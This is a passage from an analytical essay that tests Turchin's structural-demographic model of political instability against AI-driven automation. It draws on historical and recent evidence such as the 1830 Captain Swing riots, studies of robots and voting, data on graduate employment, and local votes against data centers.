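| The elite grows by 50% | 1.50 |
| The number of elite posts falls by a third | 1.00 |
| Distrust of government rises from 80% to 100% | 0.83 |
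| Half of all workers lose their jobs | 0.57 |

The last row shows a serious flaw in the formula. The relative wage covers only people who have jobs, so mass unemployment has no effect on mass mobilization potential as long as the remaining workers keep their pay. Mass unemployment also leaves more of GDP to the elite, which lowers elite mobilization potential. A forecaster who used the formula mechanically would conclude that putting half the workforce out of work had reduced the danger of unrest. Turchin would surely reject this conclusion, and he could repair the formula by counting the unemployed as workers who earn nothing. He had little reason to do this before, because past unemployment usually pushed wages down as well.

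The row on wages is also uncertain. Georgescu attributes much of the stagnation in American pay to automation, while Turchin, in his essay on AI, gives more weight to workers' loss of bargaining power. If he is right, strong unions or a higher minimum wage could keep pay rising with GDP even as AI spreads. But unions bargain by threatening to strike, and that threat is much weaker once an employer can replace the strikers with software.

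### Lawyers and dividends outside the index

Turchin worries most about the loss of jobs for young lawyers, but this has almost no effect on his index. The formula counts only government posts, and his modern model treats their number as constant.

Mintz (2026), in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, argues that the fate of educated people has historically depended less on their numbers than on whether institutions could absorb them. He regards the decades after the Second World War, when universities were hiring rapidly, as the exception. If he is right, forecasters should measure job openings as carefully as graduates. AI makes this more important because employers can cut openings within a year, while a student who has started law school needs several years to change course. In a reply to a reader, Turchin suggested that the state create jobs for surplus elites, but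 AI could eventually do those jobs too.

The formula also uses the average income of the elite, which can rise while most of its members get poorer. In the two groups of law graduates, about half of all graduates earn around $60,000 and a quarter earn around $190,000. If AI halved the lower salary and tripled the higher one, the average across the two groups would double, from about $103,000 to $210,000. The index would then show a more contented elite, even though two-thirds of these graduates had lost half their pay.

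The relative wage also leaves out ordinary people's income from outside work. Suppose the government in the first example taxed AI profits and paid every person a dividend equal to a quarter of the new GDP per person. Half the population works, so the dividends would come to half of GDP per person for each worker, the same as the wage. Ordinary people as a group would keep their old share of the doubled economy, but the relative wage would still be 0.5. If Turchin counted the dividend as income, the measure would return to 1.0, and the PSI would fall to half its original level. Income from pension funds and other investments has the same effect on a smaller scale.

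A dividend might not prevent unrest. People may value work for its status, and an ambitious graduate with a comfortable payment from the state could still resent having no career. Relative wages served as a proxy for both income and social position when most people had to earn a living, but with a large dividend, income would no longer track position, and researchers would have to measure each separately.

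The equations stop making sense as the relative wage approaches zero. Elite numbers grow in proportion to (*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*, which increases without limit, as does mass mobilization potential. With *w*₀ at 1, elite numbers grow nine times as fast at a relative wage of 0.1 as at 0.5, and 99 times as fast at 0.01. With *μ*₀ at 0.002, the whole population would join the elite within about five years at a relative wage of 0.01. Stachowiak and Pasek's extra term would keep the elite below 100% of the population, but the equation would still describe people getting rich by hiring cheap workers in an economy that hardly needed workers.

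The formula is therefore somewhat useful if AI moderately reduces the relative wage, as long as somebody measures the elite directly. It can't be used for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

### When governments no longer need people

All structural-demographic forecasts assume, outside their equations, that discontented people can threaten a government. Peasants who stopped paying rent or taxes could ruin their rulers, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd.

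*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this power without a sudden takeover by machines. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of responsive government partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed skilled workers built schools, and those that needed large armies extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence, though less visible than elections, may do more to keep governments attentive to the public.

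AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, a government could fund itself by taxing the profits and would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive. Automated police and military systems would need fewer people who might disobey. Better surveillance could let a government predict protests and stop them before they grow. AI might also draft and interpret laws, making them harder for ordinary people to understand or challenge.

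Oil states are the nearest existing example. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues tax their citizens less and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups, so they can ignore almost everyone else.

These states can still have revolutions. Iran's government got most of its revenue from oil in 1978, and the shah fell a few months later. The case also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because strikes by oil workers helped bring him down. He didn't need most Iranians' taxes, but he did need people to pump the oil and soldiers to defend him. AI might let a government do without both the workers and the soldiers.

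The PSI already contains a crude version of this argument, because a government that paid off its debts with AI revenue would have an index of zero. The forecast of calm might well be correct, but the calm would no longer be evidence that people were well off or that the government was responding to them. The index is low when the population is prosperous, the elite is united or the state is strong, and AI could make the state strong even if the population were poor and the elite divided.

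Without workers' bargaining power, a crisis might also fail to reduce inequality. After the Black Death, labor became scarce and wages rose, but employers in an automated economy could replace missing workers with more computers, so a smaller population would not make labor scarce. Reform would be less likely too. In the four cases in *Crises Averted*, rulers made concessions because they faced growing unrest, and a ruler who could suppress unrest easily would have less reason to. Structural-demographic theory would then have correctly described how the cycle begins but not how it ends, because inequality could stay high indefinitely.

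Elites might still fight among themselves. Ministers, generals and company owners could compete for control of the AI systems, and they would not need mass support to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if people can control them, do not build independent power bases as human officials do. This would help whoever gave the orders, so rivals would have more reason to fight for that position. Turchin's emphasis on elites may therefore hold up better than the rest of his theory, although the conflict would likely be a coup rather than a mass revolt.

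Losing bargaining power also doesn't have to make people poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Voters in a democracy could use their present influence to secure a lasting share of AI's profits. But the companies gaining from AI might also gain political influence, and governments competing with foreign rivals might resist anything that slowed them down. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop disempowerment.

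### How fast institutions change

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the best case for expecting older patterns to continue. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

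Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains the reasoning in earlier work by Narayanan and Kapoor with an example that applies to the lawyers Turchin discusses. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt it is diffusion, which depends on wider social processes. A model may be able to do a junior lawyer's work years before most firms reorganize around it.

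If AI spreads slowly, the theories' assumptions would stay valid for longer. Governments still fund themselves largely by taxing workers, and people still staff their armies. As of July 2026, there was also little sign of a sudden collapse in employment. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market.

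A slow change isn't necessarily a peaceful one, however. Structural-demographic theory is about pressures that build over decades. Return to the example in which GDP per person doubles and wages do not rise, with an elite that starts at 1% of the population and *μ*₀ at 0.002. If the doubling takes ten years, Turchin's equation puts the elite at 1.9% by the end of it, and the index has risen 2.4-fold. If it takes thirty years, the elite reaches 3.7% and the index has risen almost ninefold. Society has had more time to adapt, but the equation has also had more time to add surplus elites. (On a fixed date the faster change is still worse. Thirty years after it began, the index would be 23 times its starting level.)

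The equation leaves out adaptation, which is where Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest. Over thirty years, students can choose other careers and governments can change taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less welcome kind of adaptation, in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. That would leave fewer disappointed lawyers, because fewer people would train as lawyers, but it would also make the country more dependent on AI.

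The two sides disagree mainly about timing and competition. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose to those that do not, so slow adopters may not survive long enough to affect how fast automation spreads. A trading firm faces more of this pressure than a court, which has no competitors. The cycle theories will therefore probably remain usable for longer in countries where courts, professional bodies and civil services can delay automation. Even there, a forecaster should check each decade whether the government still depends on its people.

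### How unrest could affect AI

Instability may change how governments and companies develop AI, in either direction. A government that fears a mutiny has the strongest reason to replace soldiers and police with machines, so high political stress could speed up the loss of popular power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In that case the PSI would rise, the government would automate its security forces, and the predicted uprising would not happen. The forecast would look wrong, even though the pressure behind it had permanently changed the country.

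Political division also makes AI harder to regulate. Turchin doubts that a polarized and gridlocked American government can adopt the measures needed to absorb the shock, and Balcazar expects polarization to make redistribution harder. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. He wrote that the American government had resisted regulation by the states and left it to Congress, so the only limits on the races were financial and physical (Ferguson 2026).

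A crisis could tighten those limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment because they assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The kind of debt crisis Dalio expects would raise interest rates and make new data centers harder to finance. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply of hardware. War might also lead governments to spend heavily on military AI, so its overall effect on the pace of development is hard to predict.

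Unrest could even come before the economic damage. Ferguson observes that the public is increasingly uneasy about harms, such as unemployment, that have not yet appeared and may never appear. The PSI would not capture this unease, because it measures wages people have already lost and debts governments have already run up. People who expect to lose their careers may protest while their pay is still rising. If they win limits on automation, the fall in wages may never happen, and a forecaster looking only at wage data would not understand why they had protested.

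The timing of AI's arrival could matter as much as its speed. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin 2025) compares a society approaching a crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. The ball is very hard to stop, but at the crisis the valley opens and the ball may go in many directions, which represent outcomes from peaceful reform to complete collapse. If Turchin is right that the United States has reached that point, Americans will be deciding how to govern AI when his theory is least able to predict what happens next. Some of those decisions may also be hard to reverse. For example, a government could build a surveillance system to deal with a few years of riots and still be using it decades later.

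## Evidence on automation and political unrest

Researchers can also directly study how automation affects politics by comparing the people or places it affected most with the rest. This requires no theory of cycles, and researchers often have thousands of cases to compare. The best historical example comes from the English countryside in 1830.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

English farm laborers threshed grain by hand to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Farmers bought more threshing machines after 1810, as the machines became cheaper and more reliable. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. They became known as the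 Captain Swing riots, after the fictitious leader whose name appeared on threatening letters.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped to cause the riots. They located machines using farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale, then compared these locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% of those with none.

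This comparison alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other local condition may have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which farmers could hardly change. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. If machines caused riots, parishes with lighter soil should have had more of both, and they did. These parishes had no more unrest than others before 1830.

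By this method, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 6.4 riots per machine. That is probably much too high, because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If the records generally included about one machine in nine, each actual machine led to about 0.7 riots.

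Even this estimate may be too high, since it implies that machines caused about 3,800 riots, when the data contain only about 3,000. The margin of error is wide, and its lower end implies about 1,900. Light soil may also have encouraged riots in other ways, for example if wheat-growing parishes suffered more from that year's poor harvest. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many they caused.

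The spread of machines was also a poor predictor of when the riots would begin. Machines had been spreading for two decades before the riots, which began after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, probably because laborers could move to the towns for work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land where laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth describe all the rioters as rural workers or local craftsmen. Automation can therefore cause serious unrest without a surplus of frustrated elites to lead it.

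### Industrial robots and elections

Studies of modern automation have mostly looked at voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated how vulnerable individual Europeans were to industrial robots. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation, rather than using current jobs, because someone who had lost factory work to a robot might now be working in a shop. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the person's country was installing robots. More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalization.

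In a related study of 14 European countries, Anelli and his coauthors found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. That feeling could make them less likely to protest, because people seldom organize if they think it is pointless.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in US local labor markets with more exposure to robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. But Trump won each of these states by less than 0.8 percentage points, and switching fewer than four voters in a thousand would have been enough to change the result in each. Many other small influences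 could therefore also have decided the election.

Votes for a radical party can greatly change a country's policies, but they are not violence. Financial crises also tend to move votes to the far right without causing civil wars. People may now express through voting some of the anger that once led to arson, since farm laborers in 1830 could not vote and most factory workers today can. These studies did not measure violence, so they can't test this explanation.

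The results may not carry over to AI either, because robots mainly replaced manual workers, whereas AI threatens many graduates, whose politics are often different. Colantone sees one hopeful sign in automation, according to Bocconi University. Foreign competition wiped out whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, so governments could in principle tax their profits to help the workers who lose out.

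### Jobs for young graduates

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting young professionals comes from the payroll company ADP's records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

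Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, although this may be partly because AI is best at knowledge that people learn from books. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the paper, they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the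 choice of method.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such effect on unemployment. It used a government survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not jump compared with the previous four summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result.

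Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead reduces employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison would already include part of any damage that built up gradually since 2022. A survey covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could also miss a moderate increase in unemployment.

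If many graduates were settling for lesser jobs, underemployment should have risen. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York counts graduates aged 22 to 27 as underemployed if their job typically doesn't require a degree. It put the rate at 42.5% at the end of 2025, and the rate was the same in the third quarter of 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The rate had reached 43.4% in October 2020 (Lichtenberg, *42% of America's recent college grads*, 2026), so it has not clearly risen since before ChatGPT.

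The underemployment rate is also a poor measure of frustrated elites. Lichtenberg reports that criminal justice majors have the highest underemployment rate, at 65.8%. A criminal justice graduate who becomes a police officer may count as underemployed by this definition despite having the career they wanted.

Unemployment has worsened more clearly, but AI cannot have caused all of the increase. The rate for recent graduates rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter. Olson (2026) reports in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* that graduates lost their old advantage in early 2019, before either ChatGPT or the pandemic.

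There are at least two other explanations. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. The rate rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers reason that managers find it harder to train inexperienced staff from a distance, CBS News reports. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, blames low hiring throughout the economy. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that the information sector, often considered especially exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

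These explanations do not rule out an effect of AI. The gap between occupations in the ADP data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work or leave out technology firms. Remote work and weak hiring may explain most of the general rise in graduate unemployment, while AI explains part of the difference between occupations. So far, AI has probably made it harder for young people to start certain careers, but it has not produced a large new class of unemployed graduates.

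### Pay, labor's share and trust in government

In ADP's figures, base pay in exposed occupations has not fallen relative to pay elsewhere. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most to the best-paid workers. They still fit poorly with the theory that falling relative wages drive unrest, unless job openings decline first and pay falls later.

An effect this small is unlikely to be visible in labor's share of national income. Suppose that, without AI, young workers in exposed jobs would have made up 2% of the workforce and earned 70% of average pay. If AI eliminated 19% of their jobs and none of the displaced workers found other work, total pay would fall by about 0.3%. With output unchanged, labor's share would drop from 60% to about 59.8%. The share had also been falling in the United States since about 2000, so a further decline would not by itself show that AI was the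 cause.

Americans trusted the federal government about as little in 1994 as they do now, so AI cannot have caused most of the distrust. The European research on robots is more informative than this national average because it compares people who were more and less exposed to automation in the same period.

### Votes against data centers

Organized opposition to AI in the United States has mostly concerned data centers. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future projects by about two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centers, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

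On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several towns there banned data centers outright while others banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about electricity and water supplies, noise and the amount of land the sites use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026) likewise emphasizes utility costs and pollution.

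The 40 wins out of 41 probably overstate the opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, so the opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted.

Candidates for higher office also took up the issue. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told her that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers.

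This is normal politics. The opponents campaigned, the voters decided, and a company that loses can build elsewhere or try to change the voters' minds. A forecaster who counted these votes as instability would have to count most other local disputes over land too. Opposition becomes instability when people use force or threats to get what they could not win legally, or when they refuse to accept a result.

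### Threats and attacks

Some opponents of AI have already used force or threats. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Ellis, Elinson and Li report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against OpenAI and Anthropic staff.

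In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers", according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings.

These incidents are serious but small in scale. The attack on Altman's house killed nobody, so it would not enter Turchin's database of lethal political violence. The incidents are also much smaller than the Captain Swing riots, when crowds destroyed or damaged machines all over the countryside. They fit the broader American pattern of recent years, in which most opposition is peaceful and individuals or small groups commit most of the violence.

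### Elite overproduction or simpler causes

Structural-demographic theory is one of several possible explanations for opposition to AI, and each makes different predictions. People may also oppose AI because they have lost work, because a data center raises their bills, or because they fear the technology itself.

| Explanation | Who should lead | Where opposition should be strongest | What should reduce it |
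|---|---|---|---|
| Elite overproduction | Educated people shut out of the careers they expected | Places with many such people | More elite positions |
| Job loss | Displaced workers | Places where AI has replaced the most work | Other jobs nearby |
| Local costs | Residents and local groups | Near proposed data centers | Lower bills, less noise, or another site |
| Fear of AI | People who expect a catastrophe | Near AI labs, or anywhere | Convincing safety measures or a pause |

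The local effects of data centers best explain the November votes. The measures concerned buildings, and voters mainly complained about power, water and noise. Brown is also a poor example of a frustrated would-be elite, since he had already served three terms in the Senate. Statewide support for a ban in Ohio is only weak evidence against this explanation, because people far from a data center may still expect it to raise their electricity bills.

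The violence is harder to classify. Wilkins connects the attack on the lab with anxiety about an AI catastrophe, which would have little to do with wages or careers. A manifesto against AI executives could come from an unemployed programmer or from someone who fears human extinction. Researchers would need to know the education, work history and stated motives of many attackers, and so far there have been too few to establish a pattern.

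Elite overproduction is a more plausible explanation for some of the recent youth protests abroad, although AI was not their main target. In India, a 30-year-old graduate of Boston University started a parody party in May 2026 after the chief justice compared certain activists and unemployed young people to cockroaches. Lichtenberg reports that it grew into a protest movement, mainly against leaks of national exams, including the one that selects future doctors. The education minister resigned in July. Turchin's theory would predict both an educated leader and anger over unfair competition for scarce positions, and the movement resembles the unrest among failed examination candidates in Qing China.

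Nepal is a less clear case. In September 2025, young protesters burned government buildings and forced the prime minister to resign, and at least 76 people died. The protesters were angry about a ban on social media and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online. Youth unemployment was about 21%. This could be a revolt of people with blocked ambitions, but unemployment, corruption and the ban might explain it just as well.

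One test would compare American towns with similar data center proposals but different numbers of underemployed graduates. If elite overproduction matters, opposition should be stronger in towns with more of these graduates, and they should be unusually common among its leaders. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that towns with many graduates are better at organizing. If local costs are the main cause, the number of graduates should matter much less than the expected increase in bills.

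Payroll data could help to test the job-loss explanation. If that explanation is right, unrest should rise first where employers have stopped hiring young people for work exposed to automation, and, as in 1830, the effect should be weaker where other jobs are easy to find. Under Turchin's theory of elite overproduction, however, a law graduate who finds steady work in a warehouse should remain a potential rebel, because she still lacks the career she trained for even though she has an income again.
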